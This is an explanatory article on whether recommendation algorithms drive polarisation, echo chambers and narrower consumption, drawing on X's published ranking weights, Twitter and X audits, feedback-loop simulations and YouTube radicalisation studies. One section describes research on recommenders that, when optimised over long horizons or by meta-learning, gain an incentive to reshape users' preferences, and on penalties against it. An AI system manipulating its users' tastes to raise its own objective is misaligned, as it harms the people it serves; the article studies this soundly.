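# Polarisation, Echo Chambers and Consumption Diversity as Objectives for Recommendation Algorithms

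## What is a recommender, and what are polarisation, echo chambers and consumption diversity?

A recommender is a system that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or news stories, for each user. Facebook's feed, YouTube's suggested videos and Spotify's personal playlists all come from recommenders. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommenders from search engines, which need a typed query and return much less personalised results. It also warns against equating recommenders with social media, because a platform's effects also depend on how it displays content, what controls it offers and what its users create and share.

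Critics have long suspected that recommenders divide people politically (polarisation), surround them with like-minded people (echo chambers or filter bubbles) and narrow what they read, watch and hear (a loss of consumption diversity). Public debate often conflates these outcomes, but they are different and need separate measures.

### How a feed puts posts in order

X (formerly Twitter) publishes much of the code behind its default "For You" feed, so it is the easiest large platform to follow in detail. This example uses one post, a photograph of a street festival, and one user who has just opened the app.

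According to X, the system first gathers candidate posts from two sources. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a component that searches everyone else's posts. It converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. The festival photograph comes from the first source because the user follows the photographer.

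Next, a neural network estimates how likely this user is to take each of many possible actions on the photograph. The user might like it, reply to it, repost it or follow its author, but might also mute, block or report the author. Recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time are collectively called engagement. According to an unsigned walk-through of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the network makes about sixty separate predictions for every post.

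The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, p₁ to pₙ are the predicted probabilities that u will take each of n actions on i, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights that the platform has chosen for those actions. The system then sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top of the list. According to the walk-through, X starts this process with a few thousand posts and shows the user 35. A recommender's ranking objective is the quantity it is designed to maximise when it orders items, which in this design is weighted predicted engagement.

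X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. With those four weights and some invented probabilities, three posts might score as follows for one user.

| Post | Like (× 0.5) | Repost (× 1) | Reply (× 5) | Report (× −234) | Score |
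| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: festival photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.160 |
| B: attack on a politician's record | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.263 |
| C: insult to that politician's voters | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.126 |

The feed would show B, then A, then C. The user is more than three times as likely to like the photograph as to like the attack, but is more likely to reply to the attack, and a reply weighs ten times as much as a like. The user is most likely to reply to the insult. Without the report term, the insult would score 0.36 and rank first, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers its score by 0.234.

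As Antipov recounts, the weights in X's score multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. After the release, some people misread the weights and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, which is 234 divided by 0.5. X's developers added an explanation to the code the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to influence the score at all.

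X then adjusts the summed scores, which can reverse the order. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account, and an author's second post in the list keeps 62.5% of its score. If B were a stranger's second post, its score would fall to about 0.123 and it would drop from first place to last. X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the user follow each other. If the photographer and the user did, A would score 0.31 and come first. In both cases the order changes because of the platform's settings, while the user's tastes stay the same.

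Those settings change often, so any quoted weight needs a date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted the frequent changes after the company first released code in 2023. In December 2026, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release, put the weight of a like at 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" at 55.72, up from 43.2 in August.

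The published code may also be an incomplete or inaccurate guide to X's system. X says it wants people to be able to judge "whether the system is fair", but Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) recalls that the 2023 release left out various elements. Commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* raised the harder problem that outsiders cannot check whether the published code is the code X runs.

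Facebook works in much the same sequence. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), the system collects posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Other models then predict, for instance, how likely the user is to scroll past a post or to follow a link out of Facebook. The system combines these predictions into a "relevance score" and sorts the posts by it. Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) already described layers of models that reduced thousands of candidate posts to a few hundred.

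Besides recorded behaviour, Facebook uses survey answers. Meta asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses their answers to predict which other posts people will find worthwhile. It is hard to say how much this counts, because Meta does not publish its weights, so people outside the company cannot do the calculations for Facebook that X's release allows them to do for X.

### Exposure, consumption and diversity

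The 35 posts that reach the screen are the user's exposure, which means what the recommender shows, whether or not the user reads or plays it. Consumption is what the user actually reads, watches or plays. Suppose a news app shows someone ten political stories, five from left-leaning outlets and five from right-leaning ones. The exposure is balanced, but if the reader opens only three stories, all from left-leaning outlets, the consumption is one-sided. Researchers would therefore correctly find balance if they recorded what the app showed, and one-sidedness if they recorded clicks.

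Consumption diversity is how varied one person's consumption is over a stated period, by a stated measure. If a listener plays a hundred techno tracks by a hundred different artists in a week, their listening is varied by artist but very narrow by genre. Over a year, their listening might be varied by genre too, if they move to a new genre every month.

Aggregate diversity is how varied the consumption of all users taken together is, and it can move in the opposite direction from the diversity of each person's consumption. For example, a thousand listeners might each play only one genre but cover every genre between them. If they all switched to the same playlist of twenty songs from twenty genres, each person's listening would become more varied, but the whole group would be playing only twenty songs.

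Platforms already build some variety into their feeds. X has a late step that penalises posts too similar to one another, and Meta tries to avoid showing several videos in a row. But Meta's rule concerns formats, so a feed could alternate between videos, photographs and links while every item supported the same party.

### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly encounter views they already hold, whatever the cause. Someone who subscribes to one partisan newspaper and discusses it in a chat group of fellow party members is in an echo chamber, even if no algorithm is involved. A filter bubble is an echo chamber produced by personalised selection. For example, a user may deliberately follow politicians from both main parties but click a little more often on one party's posts. If the recommender learns from those clicks and gradually stops showing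 the other party's posts, the user ends up in a filter bubble.

In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because people choose from what the recommender shows them, and it uses those choices to decide what to show next. They still have different remedies, since a new ranking could let the second user see both parties again but would not help the newspaper subscriber.

In *Being Digital* (1995), MIT Media Lab co-founder Nicholas Negroponte wrote favourably about the "Daily Me", a newspaper that software would assemble for a single reader. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned about the same idea in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that a democracy needs its citizens to encounter subjects and opinions they did not choose, and to share some experiences. He also drew on research into group discussion, which had found that like-minded people tend to hold more extreme views after talking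 to each other.

Sunstein describes readers who knowingly do their own filtering. The internet activist Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010, worried about filtering that people neither choose nor notice. His 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* and a widely watched talk from the same year drew partly on informal tests of Google. Pariser asked friends to search for "Egypt" and compared the first page of results from two of them. One page prominently featured the revolution then under way, while the other had no links to it.

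The journalist Jacob Weisberg soon ran a similar test with five associates of different political backgrounds, who searched for terms such as "Obamacare". Their results barely varied, and the differences did not appear to follow ideology. Both tests involved too few people to settle much. They also concerned web search, where personalisation is usually weaker than in the feeds that now cause most of the concern.

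### Ideological and affective polarisation

Polarisation has two meanings that matter here. Ideological polarisation is how far apart and how clustered people's positions on political issues are. Suppose ten voters in each of two towns place themselves on a scale from 0 (much lower taxes) to 10 (much higher taxes). In the first town, they all choose 4, 5 or 6. In the second, five choose 1 and five choose 9. The average may be 5 in both towns, but only the second has two distant camps with nobody in between.

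Affective polarisation is warmth towards the people and parties on one's own political side combined with dislike of those on the other. It need not come from disagreement about policy, since two voters who want the same tax rate may still despise each other's party.

A common instrument is the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which respondents rate how warmly they feel towards a group, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A respondent who gives their own side 75 and the other side 25 has a thermometer gap of 75 − 25 = 50. Averaging the gaps of all respondents gives a figure for the population. The gap doesn't distinguish coldness towards the other side from strong fondness for one's own. A respondent who answers 95 and 45 also has a gap of 50, despite being close to neutral about the other side.

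Improving one of these outcomes need not improve the others. Suppose someone reads the newspapers of both political camps every morning and finishes the second one furious. This reader has varied consumption and is not in an echo chamber, but their thermometer gap may be very large. Another person watches little besides gardening videos, rarely encounters a political opinion and rates both parties at 60, so their consumption is very narrow and their thermometer gap is zero. A recommender that added political variety to the second person's feed would raise consumption diversity, but it might well raise hostility too.

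The scoring formula does not account for any of this. X's prediction model scores each candidate post separately, so the other posts in the batch do not affect the result. The negative weights are meant to push down posts that this viewer would probably dislike. Post B in the example scores 0.263 for its reader whether or not it slightly worsens relations between the two parties' supporters. More generally, Stray and colleagues write that society may suffer if a recommender serves only the well-being of individuals.

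A ranking objective is social when it rewards an effect on a population, such as a smaller average thermometer gap among a country's voters. The usual objective, the sum of individual engagement, leaves out such effects because each term depends only on one user's response to one post.

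## How could a recommender divide its users?

Researchers have proposed several ways a recommender could unintentionally divide people. Ranking by engagement may favour hostile posts. Maximising clicks may narrow what each user sees, and retraining on those clicks may narrow it further. A system that optimises over months may score better on its objective by changing what its users want. Recommenders also influence whom people follow and what creators choose to post. Studies of real users support the claim about hostile posts fairly well, but the other claims rest mostly on arithmetic, simulated users or argument.

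### Engagement-based ranking favours hostile posts

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the opposing political side drew more engagement on Facebook and Twitter. A ranking that maximises engagement should therefore favour such posts. But the evidence was correlational and could not show how much the platforms' algorithms contributed. Some users may see a lot of hostility simply because they follow angry people.

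To separate these explanations, researchers can compare a ranked feed with the latest posts from the same followed accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Their study was an audit, meaning they tested the recommender from outside by recording what it recommended under set conditions. They recruited 806 American users, whose browsers recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking chose for them. The baseline was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both sets, according to a 2023 preprint of the study.

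Political tweets in the ranked set were angrier and more hostile than those in the chronological set. In an earlier version of the paper on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, the researchers reported that 62% of the ranked political tweets expressed anger, against 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% attacked the side opposed to the tweeter's own, against 38%. Amplification is the extra exposure a ranking gives an item compared with a stated baseline, so Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts relative to a chronological feed.

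Although the ranking showed people more hostility, it did not produce a filter bubble. Tweets from the reader's political opponents rose from 11% to 16% of political tweets, while tweets from the reader's own side barely changed (48% to 50%).

Participants also said how each political tweet made them feel about people on the left and right. The ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side than the chronological tweets did, by 0.17 standard deviations. (The standard deviation here is the spread in participants' average ratings of their chronological tweets.) This effect is small, and participants were reporting their immediate reactions, so it doesn't show a lasting change in attitudes.

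Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political ones. Twitter's experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So, at least for politics, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted.

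The researchers then built a third feed by picking the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from their set of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference might therefore reduce hostility while reinforcing echo chambers. The third feed also did not significantly change how users felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

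That may partly reflect the small pool, since Twitter's ranking had already picked half of the twenty tweets. A full platform could probably find more civil posts from the other side. The researchers also tried ranking tweets without hostility above hostile ones when users wanted both equally. This version greatly reduced hostile posts without showing people more of their own side, which suggests the trade-off is avoidable.

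The audit was also limited to a single period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. Because the participants judged the tweets, their politics may have affected which ones they counted as hostile, although labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

### Why replies matter

A more recent audit, which studied values instead of hostility, may explain the gap between what people want and what their feeds show them. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Each user rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and a language model labelled the values expressed in the posts. The researchers then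 tested which posts from followed accounts were more likely to be promoted to the "For You" feed.

They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a feed favours values in the same order as the user ranks them, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with users' own values, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values that X amplified had a weak correlation of −0.15, so the ranking leaned slightly away from what users said they cared about.

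The results differed by party and by type of engagement.

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted things that matched their values, but often replied to things that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet X weighted them up to 27 times as much as likes in the code it released in 2023, and ten times as much in August 2026. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a "flywheel". For example, a Democrat argues with a post that goes against their values, X predicts that they will reply to similar posts and shows them more, and they argue with those too.

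The evidence for the flywheel is much weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The researchers had value labels for 961 acts of engagement by 149 participants. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding about replies is based on only about 65. The data also cannot show that replying caused the later posts, which the researchers say needs a causal test. A second study did confirm the difference between the parties, with a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

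X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supported part of this explanation in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), acknowledging that angry replies had caused people to see more of the same content. Bier said that in July 2026 X gave predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X's August weights show only a fourfold increase. Bier gave no data, but if ragebait did fall that much, both audits describe a stronger effect than X's users experience now.

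The Stanford-led team that ran the 2026 audit also built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein warned that this could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Milli and colleagues found the same risk when they ranked tweets by what users said they wanted.

### Maximising clicks can remove the second favourite

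A recommender could also narrow a user's feed without favouring hostility at all. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of items from source A and 50% of items from source B, and the recommender has ten slots to fill. Ten A items bring 10 × 0.6 = 6 expected clicks. Five of each bring 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.5 = 5.5. With n items from A, the expected number of clicks is

0.6n + 0.5(10 − n) = 5 + 0.1n

Each additional A item adds a tenth of a click, so a recommender that maximises clicks will fill every slot with A. The user likes the two sources almost equally but never sees B, and the platform gains only half a click over the even split. The same would happen if the user clicked on 51% of A items, because any gap makes A the better choice for every slot. If A and B were newspapers that supported opposing parties, a reader with nearly balanced tastes would end up in a filter bubble.

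Real feeds are less extreme than this, partly because items from the same source differ, and the best B items will often beat the weaker A items. People also get bored of seeing the same source. Suppose each further item from a source is two percentage points less likely to be clicked than the one before, so that A items score 60%, 58%, 56% and so on, and B items score 50%, 48%, 46% and so on. The best ten would then include seven or eight A items and two or three B items. Boredom only changes the feed in this way if the recommender accounts for it when predicting clicks. X's main model, which scores each post separately, does not.

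The example also assumes that people click mostly on their own side's material. Milli and colleagues' audit suggests that engagement doesn't simply track agreement, since Twitter's ranking increased the share of posts from users' opponents. The arithmetic may fit music genres or hobbies better than party politics. A later section examines whether people's consumption narrows in practice.

### Learning from choices the system has shaped

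In that example, the recommender is given the user's tastes. Real recommenders have to estimate them from clicks, so a system that stops showing B also stops collecting evidence about whether the user likes B.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user consumed one item, chosen partly by taste and partly by its position in the list. The researchers compared several common types of recommender with an ideal one based on exactly how much each user would enjoy each item.

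One study measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the most similar other user, then dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one had consumed. For instance, if two people have each watched ten films and have five in common, the result is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33.

When the researchers trained a recommender only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it at every step on behaviour it had already influenced, the overlap rose above the ideal and kept growing, without making users any better off. This happened with every recommender except the one that chose at random. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like their neighbours'.

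This is a loss of variety across users, not a division between them, since even randomly paired users became more alike. Chaney and colleagues argue that pressure towards the majority's taste and niche echo chambers may both come from relying too heavily on what a model currently infers about its users. But their simulation did not include political opinions, so it cannot show that the loop separates people into camps.

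The loop also makes the problem harder for a platform to notice. Engineers often test a new recommender by checking how well it predicts past behaviour. If an older recommender shaped that behaviour, new systems that resemble the old one will score better on the test.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also allows tastes to change. Its simulated user has an interest level for each of 100 items, and the recommender shows five at a time. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 2 gives about 88%. For about half of the items, each click raises the user's interest a little and each display without a click lowers it. For the rest, clicks lower interest and displays without a click raise it. Once interest in an item of the first kind is above 0, clicks outnumber displays without a click on average, and interest keeps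 rising.

The researchers tested five recommenders over 5,000 rounds. With four, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. The fifth chose items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, but much more slowly. In this model, the user's own reactions determine whether interests become extreme, and the recommender mainly determines how fast.

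Jiang and colleagues found that the best remedies were to keep showing random items and to add new items at a steady rate so that the system need not keep repeating old ones. A small amount of randomness could backfire by helping the recommender discover the most reinforcing items. A social media feed constantly receives new posts, but a user could still see the same political outlook in all of them. The "items" in the model can also be categories such as outlooks, and the supply of outlooks does not grow like the supply of posts.

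Neither simulation used data from real users. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a person's interests directly, so testing their model would require a good proxy. They also assumed that interest in one item does not affect interest in another.

### Optimising over time can reward changing the user

The loops above are side effects, because the recommenders were not designed to change users. The exception is one of Jiang and colleagues' five recommenders, which was designed to choose the items that changed interests fastest. If a recommender is designed to maximise clicks over a long period, changing its users may help it do so.

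Suppose a user clicks on six items a day, or 600 over 100 days. The recommender could instead show 20 days of material that gets only five clicks a day but gradually makes the user keener on a certain kind of outrage. If the user then clicks on eight items a day for the other 80 days, the total is 20 × 5 + 80 × 8 = 740. A system that maximises today's clicks would never start showing this material, but one that maximises the 100-day total would, because a click counts the same whether the system found what the user likes or changed it.

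*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) showed that meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how a system learns, can create the incentive to change users even when developers train the system only on immediate results. One common form of meta-learning trains many copies of a system side by side and keeps the most successful. If one copy changes its users in a way that brings more clicks later, the outer process will tend to keep that copy. In the paper's experiments, adding meta-learning could completely change a system's behaviour even though its performance measure stayed the same.

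They also tried moving copies between groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in simple test environments but failed in their simulated content recommender.

Platforms may do something similar without using meta-learning. Milli and colleagues note that companies run experiments to find the rankings that best keep users coming back. Such an experiment could select a ranking that retains people by changing their tastes, even though nobody designed the ranking to do that. None of these studies shows that this has happened.

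Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a remedy on simulated users by penalising a recommender for shifting their preferences. They judged its recommendations by the preferences users ended up with, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have had if the recommendations had been random.

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
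| --- | --- | --- |
| Those users came to have | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender looked excellent when judged by users' preferences after it had changed them, but worthless when judged by their original preferences. An engagement dashboard would show only the first score. The penalty lowered that score by about 30% but greatly improved the other two. Some improvement in those is unsurprising, since the penalty was meant to prevent such shifts, so the size of the drop is perhaps the more informative result.

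The approach requires someone to decide which changes are acceptable. People's tastes change even without a recommender, and many are glad to have discovered jazz or changed their mind about a tax. Measuring all change against a user's original preferences would count these changes as harm. The comparison with random recommendations allows for some natural change, but a random feed also influences people, and it's not obvious why its effects should be the standard.

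### Suggested connections can sort people

Platforms also suggest people to follow. A simple method is to suggest accounts that share many contacts with the user. This method needs no political data, but if most of a person's contacts support one party, their contacts' contacts probably do too. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) cites *Link Recommendation Algorithms and Dynamics of Polarization in Online Social Networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) as evidence that such suggestions can increase fragmentation and polarisation.

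Zhao, Sasahara and Chen compared this method with one that recommends posts close to the user's own opinion. They simulated 500 users with opinions from −1 to 1, each following about 15 others. Users ignore posts 0.45 or more away from their own opinion and move slightly towards the average of the rest. For example, a user at 0.2 takes in only posts between −0.25 and 0.65. Users can also repost, and they can unfollow an account they disagree with and instead follow the author of a recommended post they agree with.

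When opinions and follows changed at similar rates, recommending by opinion tended to split the network before opinions had moved far apart. Users dropped the accounts they disagreed with, and distinct camps of opinion formed later. If this happens on real platforms, surveys of political opinions could show little change while people were already losing contact with the other side.

Networks that separated early nearly always reached consensus eventually when there was no reposting, but a substantial share ended up polarised when there was. Zhao and colleagues explain that reposts spread small differences of opinion that would otherwise not have mattered, and that these differences can trap groups of users before they converge.

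But the results depended on the settings. In some runs where opinions changed much faster than follows, recommending by opinion had the opposite effect and polarisation came first. In networks that reached consensus, recommending by opinion often reduced the temporary polarisation. The researchers also chose the 0.45 threshold because it is close to the point where the model tends to split into two camps. Users in the model never react against a post they dislike, so the model leaves out the hostility that the audits of Twitter and X suggest is important. The researchers have not yet tested the model against real data.

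Zhao and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a real platform, an audit of Twitter's "Who To Follow" suggestions by Duskin and colleagues (2024). Accounts that followed the suggestions built denser but less politically uniform networks than accounts that found people through other users' endorsements. Suggestions can therefore create tightly connected groups without making them politically one-sided, and people's own choices may divide them more than the algorithm does.

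### Creators learn what spreads

Recommenders may also change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn which ones spread, and over time this changes the supply of information for everyone. A local politician might notice that careful posts about the budget reach 200 people while insults reach 20,000, and start writing more insults.

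If creators responded to engagement-based ranking by posting more hostile content, people who never use a ranked feed would see more of it too, and experiments would be harder to interpret. Suppose 20% of political posts were hostile before a platform introduced the ranking, and creators adapted until 40% were. A chronological feed would then contain about 40% hostile posts, and a ranked feed might contain 48%. An experiment comparing the two feeds would show a difference of 8 percentage points, although the ranking had raised hostility by 28 points in the ranked feed and by 20 points in the chronological one.

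Follows can hide part of the effect in the same way. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that the ranking shows them, so even a chronological feed partly reflects past recommendations. An experiment on X, described in a later section, found that people kept following such accounts after leaving the ranked feed.

Clementson's article is a commentary that makes an argument about creators but does not measure their behaviour. Milli and colleagues raise the possibility only as a limitation of their audit. Switching a few thousand scattered users to a different feed cannot test this, because creators would still be writing for everyone else. A proper test would have to change the ranking for a whole community, for long enough that its creators noticed.

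## Do video recommenders lead viewers to extreme content?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube keeps offering people more extreme versions of what they already watch. In her examples, videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Critics call this a rabbit hole. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish rabbit holes from filter bubbles, which need not become more extreme over time.

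A recommender can radicalise people in this way only if it suggests extreme videos, people watch more of them than they otherwise would, and the videos change what people think. Researchers have found viewers who moved to extreme channels and recommendations that lead to such channels, but little sign that the recommendations caused the move. However, nearly all the evidence about what YouTube recommends dates from 2019 or later, and YouTube changed its recommender that year to spread less of this material.

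### Commenters who moved to the Alt-right

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected 330,925 videos and more than 72 million comments from 349 channels. They sorted 281 of the channels into three communities of increasing extremity and used the other 68, which belonged to media outlets such as Vox and the Guardian, for comparison.

The mildest category was the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. Alt-lite channels deny supporting white supremacy but often entertain ideas associated with it, such as the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory. Alt-right channels promote fringe ideas such as a whites-only state. Two researchers labelled most of the channels by hand and reserved the Alt-right label for the most extreme.

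Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had no data on who watched which videos, so they used comments as a stand-in for viewing. They took everyone who had commented only on the milder communities' videos in 2017, then checked what those people commented on in 2018. They did the same for people who had commented only on the media outlets' videos.

| Channels commented on in 2017 | Users | Still commenting in 2018 | Commented on an Alt-right video in 2018 | Share of those still commenting |
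| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web | 1,251,674 | 619,501 | 74,534 | 12.0% |
| Alt-lite only | 777,106 | 352,938 | 44,017 | 12.5% |
| Intellectual Dark Web only | 420,116 | 206,053 | 14,268 | 6.9% |
| Media outlets only | 696,297 | 214,600 | 7,809 | 3.6% |

The 12% is a share of only the half of the group that the researchers could find in 2018. As a share of all 1,251,674 people, the figure is about 6%. Most of those who reached the Alt-right commented on only one or two of its videos.

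The researchers also found that roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the milder communities. Fewer than 6% had earlier commented only on videos from media outlets. So a large part of the Alt-right's active audience came through milder channels, mostly those of the Alt-lite.

But people also moved in the other direction, and the audiences mixed more than a one-way pipeline would suggest. Among those who had commented only on Alt-right channels in 2017 and were still commenting in 2018, about 45% commented on Alt-lite videos and 54% on the media outlets. These shares are high partly because the other groups are much bigger. Alt-lite videos drew about 21 million comments in 2018 and Alt-right videos under 3 million, so anyone who tries something new is more likely to come across an Alt-lite video than an Alt-right one.

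Comments are also an imperfect measure of viewing. The researchers read 900 of them and found only five that criticised the video, so most commenters probably sympathised with what they watched. But someone who had watched Alt-right videos for years before first commenting would look like a new viewer.

Comments also cannot show why a viewer moved toward extreme content. The viewer might have clicked on a recommendation, followed a link from another site or searched for a guest's name. Joe Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer, so a viewer could get from Rogan to Spencer by looking up the people in each video. Some channels also changed their content. The Golden One, one of the most-viewed Alt-right channels, began mostly with videos about working out and gaming, so a loyal viewer could have reached the Alt-right without leaving the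 channel. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) similarly treats extremism as the result of both what viewers want and what platforms encourage creators to make.

### Where the recommendations led

To examine the recommender itself, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recorded more than two million video recommendations and about 14,000 channel recommendations (the "related channels" listed on a channel's YouTube page) between May and July 2019. They then simulated a viewer who starts at one channel and follows five recommendations at random, favouring those that YouTube showed most often. They ran this random walk 10,000 times from each community.

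Walks that followed channel recommendations reached an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time when they started from the Alt-lite and about 1.5% when they started from the Intellectual Dark Web. Moving between the two milder communities was much easier, and a quarter of the walks from the Intellectual Dark Web reached an Alt-lite channel.

Only about 0.05% of simulated walks from the Alt-lite reached the Alt-right through video recommendations. Even that figure is probably too high, because more than three-quarters of the video recommendations pointed to channels outside the study, and the simulated viewer never followed those.

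There was therefore a narrow route to the Alt-right, mainly through the lists of related channels. It is hard to link this route to the commenters who moved, because their comments ended in 2018 and the recommendations came from 2019. The researchers also collected the recommendations without logging in, so YouTube had no viewing history with which to personalise them. They said they could not make bold claims about the recommender's role.

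In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) categorised nearly 800 political channels and estimated how much traffic YouTube's recommender sent between the categories. They concluded that it favoured mainstream channels and that their data refuted the claims about radicalisation. However, in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) reported that 16% of the pathways led from moderate channels to extreme ones. Most of those led to the left, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as extreme.

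McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, pointed out that Ledwich and Zaitsev's results apply only to new users with no viewing history. The random walks have the same weakness. Rabbit holes are supposed to form because YouTube bases its recommendations on what someone has watched, but both studies collected recommendations without a viewing history.

### What people watched

Records of real viewing avoid this problem because YouTube has personalised its recommendations for the people whose viewing was recorded. In a 2021 study of such records, Homa Hosseinmardi and others analysed the browsing of more than 300,000 people in a nationally representative panel (University of Pennsylvania, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*).

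The records ran from 2016 to 2019, so most predate YouTube's changes. According to the study's summary, reprinted in MindBlog's *YouTube algorithms do not appear to drive attention to radical content* (2021), the far-right audience was small and did not grow. The audience for "anti-woke" channels did grow, and people in both groups watched more over time. The researchers found little evidence that the recommender was responsible.

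One reason was that people who watched radical videos on YouTube tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web. Another was that viewing did not become more radical, on average, as a session went on, as would be expected if the recommender were leading people to increasingly extreme videos.

The recommender still mattered. Haroon and colleagues cite figures from this study showing that 31.8% of views of extreme videos began with a recommendation beside another video and 8.5% began on the homepage, about 40% in total. Some of those viewers would have found the videos anyway, but the records don't show which ones because they list only the pages people opened, not the recommendations they ignored.

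### Automated viewers with a history

Researchers can see every recommendation if they simulate the viewers. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 sock puppets, automated browsers that imitate users. Each built a viewing history by playing 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded its homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestion up to 20 times.

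The researchers estimated each video's politics from the people who had shared it on Twitter:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R and L are the numbers of well-known right-wing and left-wing accounts that those people followed. If they followed 90 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, the slant would be (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and the very-right category starts at 0.6.

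The homepage reflected the sock puppets' politics. The top recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right sock puppets, and a very-left video for 58% of the very-left ones. But for about 16% of the very-left sock puppets, the top recommendation was a right or very-right video.

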